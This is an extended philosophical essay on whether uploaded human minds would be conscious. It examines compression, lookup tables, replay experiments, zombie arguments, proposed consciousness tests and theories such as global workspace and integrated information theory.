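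If Joe's experience faded like this, he would not be wrong about anything. Mogensen objects that if every reduction preserves the character of the experience, the robot still has it, and if the last reduction destroys it, it disappears suddenly. Bostrom could answer that the last of 86 billion replacements would remove only a tiny quantity of experience. A more serious problem is that Bostrom's reasoning gives no reason to expect a reduction in Joe's case, because Joe's chips are reliable. If computation is enough for experience, as Bostrom assumes, reliable chips should support a whole experience.

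Suppose a company runs Ruth's emulation on two computers in step, so that one can take over if the other fails. On Bostrom's view, there are two streams of experience. Switching off the spare would therefore remove half of the experience without changing what the emulation does or says.

### Shrinking a program without changing what it does

Chalmers's chips do the same job as the neurons they replace. An employer of uploads would be more interested in getting the same job done with less computation. *Compilers*, the tools that prepare a program to run, already do this for ordinary software by rewriting it to be faster while keeping its results the same.

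For example, a very small program might decide whether an upload complains about a noise. It has three yes-or-no inputs: whether the noise is loud, whether it is near, and whether the upload is tired. The program counts the yeses and calculates a limit by dividing 6 by 3. If the count is at least the limit, the upload complains. The program also works out a "mood" from the inputs, in a hundred steps, but no other part of the program uses the result.

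Engineers could shrink this program in four steps.

- They fold the constants. 6 ÷ 3 is always 2, so they write 2 and drop the division.
- They delete the code that never affects the output, which here means the mood.
- They replace the counting circuit with a smaller one. The upload complains if the noise is both loud and near, or if the upload is tired and the noise is either loud or near. Four logic gates can do this without counting anything.
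- They replace the circuit with a lookup table of the eight possible cases.

| Loud | Near | Tired | Complains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five versions of the program complain in the same four cases. Nobody thinks any of them feels annoyed. But if the mood had been real, the engineers would have removed it at the second step, and no test of the output would have revealed the loss.

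Whether engineers could remove a person's mood from an upload without changing its behaviour depends on which responses they have to preserve. People who discuss uploading online sometimes say that it could not be done, because one can always ask a person what she is thinking or how she feels. If the engineers must preserve her response to every possible input, this is right. Any state she could report affects some possible output, so they would have to keep whatever produces the report. But a company might preserve only the responses it expects to need. If nobody will ever ask an accountant about her childhood, the company doesn't need her memories of it. If it plans to shut an upload down in ten seconds, it needs almost nothing in the upload.

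Engineers would also find it hard to confirm that the behaviour had stayed the same. They can test a circuit with ten yes-or-no inputs on all 1,024 combinations, but a large piece of a brain has too many possible inputs to test, so they would need a mathematical proof or have to settle for a sample. If they recorded the piece for a week and trained a smaller network to imitate it, the network could go wrong on the first input that the week did not include. A proof is sometimes available. For example, one can rewrite a network with loops as a larger one without loops that gives the same outputs for a fixed length of time, which is the starting point of the unfolding argument.

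### A lookup table for a whole mind

The noise program needs only eight entries in its table, but each further yes-or-no input doubles the number. Ten inputs need 1,024 entries, twenty need about a million, and a thousand need 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table that stored one entry on every atom would fill about 10²²¹ universes.

A mind takes in far more than a thousand yes-or-no inputs, which can encode only about 125 typed characters, or one fairly long sentence. Each of Ruth's eyes sends signals to her brain along about a million nerve fibres, many times a second, and her reply to a question can depend on something she saw years ago.

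Block described the most famous machine of this kind in 1981. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It could pass for a person, but Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster, and that any intelligence it showed would be its programmers'. He knew nobody could build it, but he wanted to show that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on the answers themselves. Many people would say the same of experience with even more confidence, though this judgement is an intuition about a machine too large to exist.

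The obvious way to fill in a table for Ruth is to run her full emulation through every possible conversation and store the replies. If the emulation is conscious, this would defeat the table's purpose, because it would produce vastly more experience than using the finished table could avoid.

Engineers could practically replace each simulated neuron with a small lookup table that gave its next state for each combination of present state and input, provided that they described both coarsely enough. The neurons would still affect one another as before, so Chalmers's principle would cover the result. It would not cover a single table for the whole brain, which would contain no interacting neurons.

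Some real programs fall between these two extremes. In the Game of Life, each square on a grid switches on or off according to a simple rule that depends only on the square and its neighbours. A program called Hashlife stores how large patterns developed, and when one recurs, it inserts the stored result instead of computing the steps in between. An emulation could handle routine thoughts the same way.

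### Whether compression could turn people into zombies

Participants in internet forums have worried about this for more than a decade. They imagine a population of conscious uploads who truthfully say "I'm conscious". An AI compresses them into smaller and smaller programs with the same outputs. A very small program can print "I'm conscious" without being conscious, and at some stage the uploads may begin to say it in the same way. Nobody can identify that stage, and perhaps there isn't a definite one. The danger would come from routine software, for example if a company moved an upload to a newer computer that optimises programs automatically, perhaps without telling the customer.

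Some forum participants argue that if compressed uploads behave identically to the originals, then consciousness never had any effect, which they find as hard to believe as p-zombies. But consciousness may do a job in the original upload that something else does in the compressed one, just as a dialysis machine can do the job of a kidney.

Others argue that because brains use so much energy, natural selection would probably not have produced consciousness if the same abilities could have evolved using less. An optimiser would therefore keep it. This is a fair reason to expect consciousness to survive the first few rounds of compression, but brains evolved from cells and under a limited food supply, and computers have different constraints. Memory is plentiful in a computer, for instance, so retrieving a stored answer may take fewer resources than computing a new one.

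A third group holds that a person is an algorithm, so a giant table that gave the same answers as the person would still be that person. This stretches the word "algorithm", because looking up an answer and working it out are different procedures, even if they always produce the same result.

The most interesting reply is to rerun Chalmers's argument with compressed parts. Suppose engineers compress only the small region that handles colour in Ruth's brain and keep every signal that it sends to the rest. If they switched between the old circuit and the smaller one, the rest of her brain would receive the same signals, so she would not notice any change in the colours she experienced. If such an unnoticed change is implausible when the new circuit is a faithful copy, it seems about as implausible when the circuit is simpler. Chalmers already allows something similar, because his chip has to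 match what a neuron does to its neighbours but need not copy the chemistry inside.

Chalmers's argument weakens as the compressed region grows. Joe's case was strange because his experience faded while his judgement stayed intact. Once the engineers compress the processes by which Ruth judges and remembers what she sees, her judgement may disappear along with her experience. In that case she would still say "bright red", but she would not be a rational, conscious person making a mistake, and there might be no one left to make one. Chalmers's reason for rejecting fading does not apply to this case, and nothing else in his argument rules it out.

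He does not claim otherwise, since his principle concerns only systems that share a fine-grained organisation. He defines "fine enough" as detailed enough to fix behaviour. But treating the whole brain as a single part with an enormous number of states would also fix behaviour, and almost any program with the right outputs could then count as having the same organisation. His argument needs a finer level than this, but he doesn't specify how much finer. If functionalism is true, a full emulation therefore keeps its experience, and a lightly optimised one probably does. A compressed upload with the same outputs as Ruth may not, and engineers would not know how far they could compress it before experience was lost.

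### Playing back a brain's activity

Compression preserves behaviour but changes the activity that produces it. Gidon, Aru and Larkum devised a replay experiment that instead preserves the activity and changes its causes. The five-neuron simulation was one version of this experiment. In the original thought experiment, a woman presses a button when she sees a green light, while equipment records every neuron in her brain. Gidon and colleagues then alter her brain in three steps and ask after each one whether she still sees green.

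1. Electrodes force each neuron to fire exactly as it did in the recording. The neurons no longer make one another fire, but her finger presses the button as before.
2. A light-activated switch blocks all the connections between her neurons. The electrodes control the firing anyway, so the firing doesn't change.
3. Surgeons cut out her visual cortex, keep it alive and continue the playback in both pieces. They could go on cutting until single neurons lay scattered over the globe, each firing on schedule.

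Few people believe that scattered neurons could see green together. Yet the neurons fire in the same pattern at every step, so anyone who thinks this pattern produces experience has to explain which step ended it. On theories that identify experience with the brain's electromagnetic field, the surgery could end experience by disrupting the field. According to integrated information theory, experience is already gone at the first step, because the neurons can no longer affect one another. Gidon and colleagues find nothing in global workspace theory, as usually stated, that would rule out experience at any step. Its supporters could add that the parts of the brain must actually cause one another's activity, but they would have to justify this requirement.

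The researchers think it is hard to find a reason why replaying a brain's activity would not produce experience, since a heart would still pump blood if electrodes replayed the activity of every cell in it. But experience may differ from pumping, which is only a matter of movement. If someone replays the moves of a chess computer, the pieces go to the right squares, but nothing is choosing the moves. Functionalists and their opponents disagree partly about whether seeing green is more like pumping or more like choosing.

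Functionalists can answer, as they can about the clamped network, that the woman's experience ends at the first step because her neurons can no longer respond to other signals. Gidon and colleagues call the clamp in their simulation a *counterfactual eraser* and contrast it with glasses that turn everything green. The glasses also prevent the brain from responding to red, but they don't change its organisation, so a functionalist would not expect them to affect how green looks.

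Playback also allows a new version of the fading argument, which is awkward for functionalists. Suppose engineers run Ruth's emulation through the same Monday repeatedly, with identical inputs. On each run they make one more simulated neuron play back its logged activity instead of responding to its neighbours. Every neuron's activity is the same on every run, so the emulation says the same words. By the last run it is only a recording. If the recording has no experience, then experience either vanished when a single neuron was switched to playback or faded without the emulation saying so. Chalmers found both outcomes implausible in Joe's case.

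Chalmers's principle does not cover this series, because the organisation changes at every step. He could add that the half-replayed emulation, unlike Joe, is not a healthy, rational mind. If a client interrupted it with a new question, half of its neurons would keep replaying Monday. But no client interrupts, so this answer faces the same difficulty as in the case of Ruth's headache and the telephone that never rang.

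A company could create such a case by accident. If an upload opened the same spreadsheet every morning, the software running it might start to reuse the stored processing, as Hashlife does, for as long as the inputs matched the log exactly. Work that varied from day to day would produce few exact matches, so the software would have to compute most of it.

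## What an upload's words and actions can show

A client who wants to know whether Ruth's upload experiences anything will probably start by asking it. Asking could not expose a c-zombie or a p-zombie, because either would answer any question the same way as its conscious counterpart.

An upload on autopilot might be easier to detect, because its processing has changed and its behaviour may change too. It might have nothing to say about its soup, stop complaining about its chair, or do badly when a client wants the accounts in an unfamiliar format. Any of these would suggest that something was missing, but not necessarily experience, since a person with a heavy cold also has little to say about soup. A compressed upload would fail only on questions whose answers its engineers had not tried to preserve, and a client would have to ask one of those questions to notice.

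In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could think by having a judge try to tell its typed conversation from a person's. Later writers adapted his test to consciousness. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, point out that failing it is little evidence against consciousness, since dogs and infants would fail, and that passing it won't persuade anyone who thinks a machine's inner workings matter. Ruth's upload should pass easily, because it has her memories and way of talking. A better test would look for something only a conscious mind would come up with.

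### A planet of zombies

Todd Moody (1994), in *Conversations with Zombies*, thought he had found a difference in behavior between zombies and conscious people. He accepted that a zombie brought up among conscious people could learn to talk about experience as they do. But he asked what would happen on a planet of zombies, with no conscious people to learn from.

The zombies' mathematics and natural science could be much like ours. Their word "conscious" could mean only "responsive to the surroundings". They might wake with apparent memories that fitted nothing else they believed and call this dreaming, but the idea that anyone experiences a dream while asleep would baffle them. They would not be puzzled by the old question of whether one person's red might look like another person's green. Moody thinks they would also fail to understand parts of the *Terminator* films. Some shots show the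 robot's view of a scene with readouts along the bottom of the screen, and human audiences follow this because they can imagine somebody inside looking at both. Moody concludes that a single zombie could go undetected, but that a whole zombie culture would be detectable because it would lack these ideas and visitors could not explain them.

Flanagan and Polger reply by describing how zombies might invent the words. Zombies who kept walking into trees would find it useful to shout a warning, and they might come to call pointing one's light receptors the right way "seeing". If their speech centres stayed active while they recharged at night, they might recite the results in the morning and call them "dreams". Zombie philosophers could then argue, as human philosophers have, about whether dreams happened during the night or only on waking. The colour puzzle could also arise, because if two connections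 in a zombie's colour system were crossed, one on the way in and one on the way out, the errors would cancel and nobody could tell from its words. Flanagan and Polger think it extremely unlikely that zombies would develop this vocabulary, and argue only that it is possible.

Dennett (1995), in *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, rejects even the claim that zombies would be unlikely to invent words for consciousness. If they behave exactly as conscious people do, they must be exactly as likely to invent those words. This is plainly right about p-zombies, because a planet physically identical to Earth would include someone who had written Moody's article.

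Moody's claim is more plausible as a guess about creatures whose inner workings differ from ours, since their definition doesn't guarantee that they would talk as we do. In *Twilight of the Zombies*, Lloyd calls the zombies' language "Zombish". It sounds just like English, but its words for mental states refer to something else. He argues that if Zombish can be interpreted consistently, zombies remain possible, but no test could show whether anyone is a zombie.

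Moody's test would be hard to apply to uploads even if he is right. The first uploads would inherit their vocabulary from human brains, so, like zombies raised among humans, they could talk about experience without having any. If talk about sunsets and headaches died out among uploads after centuries of copying, that would not be clear evidence that they lacked experience. It might have died out because nobody paid them for such conversation, whether or not they could still enjoy a sunset.

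### Zombies that monitor themselves

Dennett, who doubts that anyone really conceives of a p-zombie, distinguishes simple zombies from complicated ones. A luna moth may be a simple zombie, which follows a scent to its mate without feeling lust. A complicated zombie, which he calls a *zimbo*, monitors its own internal states and has the equivalent of beliefs about them, including about its own beliefs.

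Among zombies, only a zimbo, which has information about its own states, could get through a demanding conversation. A judge can ask what it was like to answer the last question, and then what it is like to think about that, and a zombie without such information would soon be unable to answer. A zimbo would also believe that it was conscious. It would dread the dentist, have sexual fantasies and wonder why pain has to hurt. According to those who believe in zombies, it would be wrong about being conscious, and neither it nor anyone else could ever discover the mistake.

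Dennett concludes that people are zimboes and that nothing further separates zimboes from conscious beings. He compares consciousness to health, which is not a separate part that somebody could remove while leaving every organ working properly. He thinks consciousness isn't a separate part either. In his view, asking what consciousness is for is like supposing that a creature could climb Everest without being healthy and then asking what health is for.

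People who think zombies are possible will answer that Dennett has explained why a zimbo complains of pain, but not the pain itself. He will reply that they have gone back to imagining a simpler creature. I doubt that either side can persuade the other this way, but the idea of a zimbo is useful to both because it describes what a searching conversation with an upload can detect.

Suppose a client asks Ruth's upload which figure in the accounts it was least sure of, and whether the question annoyed it. If the engineers have paused the processing that monitors its certainty and annoyance, the upload may guess, as GY seemed to when he bet on his answers. If they have left it running, the upload is at least a zimbo and will keep giving sensible replies to further questions of this kind. Dennett would take those replies as evidence of consciousness, while Block would take them as evidence only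 of access to information.

### Where talk of experience comes from

People's reports of experience are usually good evidence because experience seems to be part of what causes them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, bases his case against p-zombies on this in *Zombies! Zombies?*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. Someone can attend to their own awareness, think "I am aware that I am aware", and say it out loud, so their awareness seems to have helped cause their speech. He thinks p-zombies seem possible because people picture consciousness as a listener that hears the voice in their head and does nothing else.

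Yudkowsky argues that people who say consciousness has no effects tend to overlook that talking about it is itself an effect. He compares them to someone who owns a black box left behind by aliens. The owner can't make the box boil water or produce gold and decides that it has no effects, even though being able to see the box is already an effect.

Chalmers saw this difficulty. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, he imagines his zombie twin writing chapter after chapter about consciousness. He accepts that his own claims about consciousness don't depend on his being conscious either, and calls this "at once delightful and disturbing" but not obviously fatal to his view. Yudkowsky thinks accepting this is absurd. Chalmers's position is consistent, but if it is right, it is a remarkable coincidence that people who say they have experience also have it.

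In *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia*, Scott Alexander is less sure what to conclude. He suggests that if a being could claim experience without having any, this would help epiphenomenalists, who think experience has no effect on behavior and so need another cause for the claims. But it would not explain why people who claim experience also happen to have it. He thinks it may help *illusionists* most, because they hold that people don't have the kind of consciousness they think they have, and so need to explain only the claims.

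Yudkowsky extends his argument from p-zombies to other cases in *The Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle*. Suppose a man across the room holds a switch connected to nothing and says that flipping it will end your consciousness. The switch affects your brain slightly, since the gravity of a one-gram object ten metres away accelerates every particle in your brain by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres per second squared. That is far less than the random jostling caused by body heat. The switch will hardly disturb whatever makes you talk about consciousness, so you have no reason to expect your consciousness to end. Yudkowsky claims only that consciousness, among other things, makes people talk about it, not that it is simply whatever makes them do so.

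Yudkowsky then uses an imaginary debate to apply the principle to neuron replacement. One speaker says that the artificial neurons don't disturb the causes of what a person says. Another objects that the neurons are a new cause, which would make the person's body talk about consciousness after the person was gone. Yudkowsky sides with the first speaker but leaves the full argument for later.

A third essay, *GAZP vs. GLUT*, traces such claims to their origin. Suppose a giant lookup table behaves just like a person and writes papers about its inner life. Yudkowsky doesn't think the table is conscious, but he asks how it came to contain those papers rather than gibberish. The obvious answer is that somebody computed it from a description of a human brain. In that case the table is like a mobile phone, which transmits talk about consciousness because a conscious person is at the other end. If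 someone instead picked the table from a vast bin of random ones because it sounded human, the talk traces back to that person. Only a table drawn by pure luck would have no such source, and Yudkowsky thinks it would not be conscious either.

This weakens an upload's testimony more than Yudkowsky's other essays might suggest. When a compressed upload says "I have a headache", we can trace the words back to Ruth, who had headaches. They are good evidence that Ruth was conscious before the scan, but they may provide very little evidence about whether the program now speaking is conscious.

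### Questioning a mind that has never heard of minds

A mind that has never heard anyone talk about consciousness can't be repeating what others have said about it. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner designed a conversational test on this principle, the AI Consciousness Test, which Udell and Schwitzgebel describe in detail.

1. The developers keep a highly intelligent machine in a "box", with no access to the internet and as little information as possible about consciousness or the brain.
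2. An examiner types questions about ideas that people grasp easily, supposedly because they have experience themselves. These include life after death, leaving one's body and swapping bodies with someone else. One sample question begins "Could you survive the permanent deletion of your program?"
3. If the machine handles these ideas well without having learned them from anyone, the best explanation is that it knows about experience from its own case.

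Passing the test would be evidence of consciousness, but a machine that failed might still be conscious. The test is also hard to set up. The machine has to know what "survive" means to understand the question, but if it knows much more, it could work out the expected reply. Ideally, any machine taking the test could discuss a film about two people who swap jobs, but only a conscious one could make sense of *Freaky Friday*, in which a mother and daughter swap bodies. Chatbots have learned from human writing, so they haven't been isolated as the test requires. In *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, Schneider says that chatbots such as ChatGPT are not conscious, although she thinks some other existing systems are serious candidates.

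Udell and Schwitzgebel argue that the test has an "audience problem". The people who want the test suspect that a machine could put on a convincing show of consciousness without being conscious, and people without that suspicion don't need it. If a machine passes, there must be some mechanical account of how it produced its answers. For example, it may have said that deletion would make it sad because it associated deletion with not surviving, not surviving with death, and death with sadness. In a person, a description of the brain's workings doesn't compete with an explanation in terms of experience, because presumably both describe the same processes. The doubters worry that this might not be true of the machine, and its answers give most of them no reason to stop worrying.

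This objection convinces me that the test could not satisfy everybody. It matters less for people with narrower doubts. Someone who worries only that a machine might repeat what it has read should be impressed by one that passes without having read anything on the subject. Udell and Schwitzgebel allow for such cases and suggest adding the questions to a tougher version of Turing's test.

The box is a bigger problem for uploads. Ruth's upload starts with memories of decades of films, funerals and conversations about how people feel. The engineers would have to remove all of that to make it ignorant, and it is hard to see how much of Ruth's language or memory they could leave. They could instead copy a newborn baby's brain and raise the upload in isolation, but that would be a dreadful way to treat a child if it turned out to be conscious.

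Schneider proposes a Chip Test for uploading. As in Chalmers's thought experiment, surgeons replace the brain bit by bit, but here the person introspects after each step and reports whether anything has gone missing. Udell and Schwitzgebel object that the test exists because we don't trust a fully replaced person who claims to be conscious, so it is unclear why we should trust someone who is nine-tenths replaced. Some philosophers think that genuine introspection can't be mistaken, because the judgement contains the experience it is about. But a doubter could then ask whether the nine-tenths-replaced person is still introspecting.

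Udell and Schwitzgebel illustrate the problem with an imaginary introspection module, which checks the person's experience by querying other regions of the brain. If a chip in one of those regions sends back the usual reply, the module detects nothing wrong, and the person says so.

### Switching the processing on and off

Because Ruth's upload is software, engineers could also run it for one hour with the disputed processing on and one hour with it off, then ask it, with the processing on, whether the two hours felt different. They could give it similar work in both hours, choose the order at random and keep the order secret. They could repeat the experiment as often as they liked without harming any tissue.

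Suppose the engineers repeat the test twenty times, and each time the upload has to say which of the two hours was the "off" hour. Someone guessing would get fifteen or more right about 2% of the time. If the upload gets eighteen right, it has almost certainly noticed something. It might have noticed only a small change, such as its coffee having no taste. To find out, the engineers would have to repeat the test with smaller and smaller parts of the processing.

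A result no better than guessing is much harder to interpret, because the upload compares the two hours from memory. If the pause did not affect memory, the upload has a complete record of the off hour, including the invoices and the client's joke. When it recalls the joke with all its processing running again, it may picture the scene vividly and assume that it experienced the scene at the time, even if it did not.

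If the pause stopped the upload from storing memories, the upload will have no memory of that hour and may report that it felt nothing. It may have felt a great deal and forgotten it, like people with transient epileptic amnesia. The upload would then identify the off hour correctly every time, but its answers would show the engineers only that they had switched off its memory.

Researchers could avoid relying on memory by asking the upload what it is experiencing while the processing is off. But its answer might come from copied habits of speech. Most people say "fine, thanks" without checking how they feel. Ruth has complained of headaches thousands of times, usually late in the day, under bad lighting, while reading a long column of figures. The circuits that learned to produce the complaint may keep producing it in those conditions whether or not anything hurts.

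Unfamiliar questions would help a little because the upload couldn't answer them from habit. For example, the engineers could give it three virtual smells that Ruth had never encountered and ask which two were most alike. But a system could answer that by using information about the smells without experiencing them, just as Block's superblindsighter could report an X that he doesn't consciously see.

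The most impressive result would be an upload suddenly announcing, during an off hour, that everything had gone dead. We should take that seriously from Ruth, since she doesn't usually say it. But an upload could report the loss only if the engineers had left running whatever it needed to notice it. Their employer might also want to hide such a report. Schneider allows that someone could build a "sham" chip that falsely signals to the rest of the brain that all is well, but she considers this difficult and unlikely. With an upload, a firm that wanted to pass an inspection could have its programmers intercept the question and return the previous day's reply.

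### How much a report should count

These difficulties weaken an upload's report of experience as evidence, but they do not make it worthless. The strength of that evidence depends on how often an upload without experience would say the same thing.

Suppose a client is talking to one of 1,000 uploads, half of which have subjective experience, so the client starts at even odds. If 99% of the uploads with experience say they have it, and 20% of those without it say the same, there will be 495 true reports and 100 false ones. The probability that an upload reporting experience has any is then 495/595, or about 83%.

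If 99% of the uploads on autopilot also report experience, there are 495 true reports and 495 false ones, so the probability stays at 50% and the client learns nothing from asking. For c-zombies this is true by definition. The table shows some cases in between, and what the client should think if the upload says it has no experience.

| Share of uploads on autopilot that report experience | Probability of experience after a report | Probability of experience after a denial |
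|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 1% |
| 50% | 66% | 2% |
| 90% | 52% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% | 50% |

A denial of experience is usually stronger evidence than a report of it, because uploads with experience hardly ever deny having it. The client's conclusion also depends on their initial estimate. Based on the figures in the first row, a client who at first thought that one upload in ten had experience should raise that estimate to about 35% after a report.

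Asking the upload again adds almost nothing, because the same program with the same habits will probably say the same thing, and so will a thousand copies of it. A second report would raise the client's confidence from 83% to about 96% if it were independent of the first.

Nobody knows what the real figures would be. To measure the 20%, researchers would need a group of uploads already known to lack experience, and if they could identify such a group, they wouldn't need to ask uploads whether they feel anything. The figure would probably change over time, because many clients would be unsettled if their accountant said it felt nothing, and the firm would have good reason to correct this in the next version.

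### Uploads that ask for a body

People who doubt that chips can support experience might still have to consider uploading, for instance if the alternative was to stay frozen in a tank. An argument that appeared online in 2026 offers them some reassurance. If the upload turned out to be a c-zombie, it would still do whatever the original person would do. That person, on learning that uploads felt nothing, would want to go back to a biological brain, so the c-zombie would arrange to move back into one, and experience would return. The argument's author thinks uploads are probably conscious anyway, and concedes that some people may feel the gap in experience has already destroyed most of what they valued.

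One supporter of integrated information theory, which implies that uploads on ordinary computers would be c-zombies, liked the argument. He said he would choose to upload because any chance of being conscious again was better than none. His main worry was losing control over what happened to him afterwards.

Others asked how the upload could find out that it lacked experience. Looking inward would not help, because it would respond to that just as a conscious person does. It would have to be persuaded by an argument about chips, and most people who heard such an argument about themselves would reply that they obviously felt something. Their uploads would say the same and stay where they were. In an earlier online discussion, someone who believed that consciousness depends on quantum physics in the brain was asked what he would think if he found out that he was an upload. He said that he would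 have to start considering a dualism like Chalmers's. In other words, he would give up his theory rather than conclude that he felt nothing, and a faithful copy of him would presumably do the same.

The argument's author answers that the upload would examine its own brain, find chips, and apply the original person's opinion of chips to itself. But suppose scientists keep Ruth's living brain in a vat, connect it to the same virtual office as her upload, and show both convincing pictures of chips inside their heads. If the upload decides that it feels nothing and asks for a biological brain, Ruth will do the same, even though she has been conscious all along and already has a biological brain.

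An upload's request to leave would be the same whether or not the upload felt anything. Competition would make such requests rarer, because uploads that wanted to leave would stop taking on work, and employers would prefer to copy people who had never worried about whether uploads feel anything.

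## What inspecting a running upload can show

An inspector can examine an upload's workings directly as well as question it. While the upload adds up a column of figures, the inspector can pause the program, read the state of every simulated neuron, change one of them, and restart the program to see what difference the change makes. Neuroscientists cannot pause a living brain or read the state of every neuron in it.

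Recording only whether each of 86 billion neurons fired in each millisecond would take about 11 terabytes a second. But the inspector would not need to store it all, because a program restarted from the same saved state with the same inputs will normally repeat itself exactly.

An inspector can answer some questions about a running upload without a theory of consciousness. If a firm sells a "full emulation" of Ruth, the inspector can compare it with the original program and find out whether someone has paused her sense of taste. To know whether the pause removed any experience, however, the inspector must know which processes produce experience, and the leading theories disagree about that.

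### Broadcasting information

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s. Most of the brain's work runs in parallel in specialised processes that share little information. They compete for a *workspace* that can hold very little at a time, and whatever enters it is broadcast to all of them at once. According to the theory, this broadcast is what makes information conscious. Stanislas Dehaene and others developed a neural version of the theory, which locates much of the workspace in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. When information enters the workspace, activity there rises suddenly and sustains itself, which is called *ignition*.

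An inspector could look for broadcast by interfering with the program, for example by changing a figure from 4,000 to 9,000 just after Ruth's upload reads it. If the upload then adds 9,000, mentions 9,000 to the client and remembers 9,000 that afternoon, many processes had access to the figure. If the total changes but the upload can't say what it has just added, the figure probably stayed inside one process. The theory then implies that the upload did not experience it.

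Pausing Ruth's taste and daydreams would leave her workspace running, so on this theory the upload on autopilot would still experience doing its accounts. It would lose that experience only if engineers routed all the work through specialised processes, and it might then struggle with unfamiliar tasks.

Broadcast is very close to what Block calls access consciousness, so he would say the inspector had found access and still had to look for experience. Global workspace theory also leaves open how much broadcast is enough for consciousness. A programmer could spend an afternoon writing five small modules that post messages to a shared board, and few people would expect the result to feel anything.

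### Self-monitoring

Higher-order theories hold that a state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. Eric Schwitzgebel's 2026 draft *AI and Consciousness* names the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau as perhaps the leading scientific defender of these theories. In Lau's version, the brain has to sort its visual activity, because some comes from things in front of the eyes, some from imagination and some from random noise. A person consciously sees an apple when this sorting mechanism treats the activity for "apple" as a reliable sign of what is in the world.

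An inspector would look for a monitoring process, one that takes another process's state as input and classifies it. She could blur the upload's image of an invoice and check whether the monitor registered the change.

An upload without such a monitor could only guess which entries were doubtful, so an employer who wanted reliable accounts would have a reason to keep it, even if engineers wanted to cut it because it doesn't add up any figures. If the theory is right, keeping the monitor would also keep the experience.

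Higher-order theorists disagree about a case that engineers could easily create, in which they delete an upload's processing for distinguishing colours but leave its monitor stuck on "I am seeing red". Some think the upload would have an ordinary experience of red, because an experience requires only the representation of seeing red. Others think there must also be a perception for the monitor to represent. The inspector could describe the upload's condition completely and still not know which view was right. Higher-order theorists also have to explain why a laptop that reports its own low battery does not count as conscious.

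### The causal structure of the hardware

Both theories so far are about what a program does, whereas integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, is about the physical machine. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) explains that the theory starts from properties every experience supposedly has. An experience exists for its own subject, is specific, forms a single whole, and has definite limits and a structure. The theory then describes what a physical system must be like to have corresponding properties. Its parts must affect one another so thoroughly that dividing the system would always lose something.

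Suppose, for example, that two switches, A and B, swap states at every step. Knowing both current states lets you predict both next states with certainty. If you cut the connection from A to B and feed B a coin toss instead, B is equally likely to be on or off at the next step, so the cut destroys one bit of information. Cutting the connection from B to A also destroys one bit.

Integrated information theory (IIT) measures integration by the cut that changes the system least. If two switches each copied only their own state, separating them would change nothing, so they would be two systems instead of one and score zero. A one-way chain, in which A affects B but B never affects A, also scores zero, because a cut from B to A removes no connection.

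The theory's actual measure, *φs*, is more complicated than this, but it also compares a whole system with its divided parts. A set of parts with a higher *φs* than any overlapping set is a *complex*, and only complexes have experience. A second quantity, Φ, adds up the causal relations inside a complex and is supposed to measure how much experience the complex has.

Integrated information theory (IIT) fits several facts about the brain. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, but its circuits are modular and mostly run one way, and people can stay conscious without it. In some seizures, huge numbers of neurons fire together and the person loses consciousness. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to the brain having few different states available in that condition.

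If IIT is right, an inspector would also need more than a log of activity. The theory implies that a silent neuron contributes to experience only if it could have fired, and the log would not show whether it could. The inspector would have to examine the chips as well as the simulated neurons, because what was once a physical link between two of Ruth's neurons is a number in the emulation, which a processor fetches from memory.

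In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) used a four-step method to calculate what this means for a very small computer.

1. They took a target system of four units, each of which was either on or off.
2. They designed a simple computer of 117 units that stored the target's rules and used them to work out its next state. The computer needed eight of its own steps for each step of the target, but it went through the same sequence of states indefinitely.
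3. They calculated the integrated information of both. The target formed one complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole had a φs of zero and broke up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6.
4. They replaced the target with another that followed a different rule. The target's causal structure changed substantially, while the computer's remained much the same.

According to the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation's *Estimate Integrated Information for Computer Architectures*, the result holds no matter how one groups the computer's gates into larger units. Findlay and colleagues conclude that, if integrated information theory (IIT) is right, a computer could reproduce a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating their neurons, without reproducing their experience.

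This calculation shows what IIT implies but doesn't test whether IIT is true. A functionalist could accept every step and take the conclusion as a reason to reject the theory. Extending the result from 117 units to a data centre also relies on an argument about design. Marshall and colleagues attribute the result to the bottlenecks through which a conventional computer funnels its operations, and these remain however large the computer is. They can't check this by exact calculation because the number of possible divisions grows too quickly. An upload would probably run on thousands of processors working in parallel, a rather different design from the one they analysed.

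The result does not depend on the computer being made of silicon. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) maintains that an artificial silicon brain would be conscious as people are if its physical causal structure were similar enough to a brain's. Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate the layout of neurons, might come closer to such a structure. Marshall and colleagues propose testing them next by the same comparison of a target with its simulation.

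### Living tissue

Block suspects that experience depends on the electrical and chemical machinery of neurons. Other biological theorists, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, connect it to life itself. A brain's most basic job is to keep a body alive by predicting and controlling things like its heartbeat, temperature and blood chemistry. Seth thinks that emotions and moods are how this regulation feels from the inside. The regulation extends down to single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves. A program has no comparable upkeep, and its owner can move it to another machine without changing it.

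In *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) go further and claim that only a living, metabolising body can be a subject of experience. They imagine a single socket that can power either a computer begging for its life or a premature baby's incubator, and argue that unplugging the computer would harm nobody.

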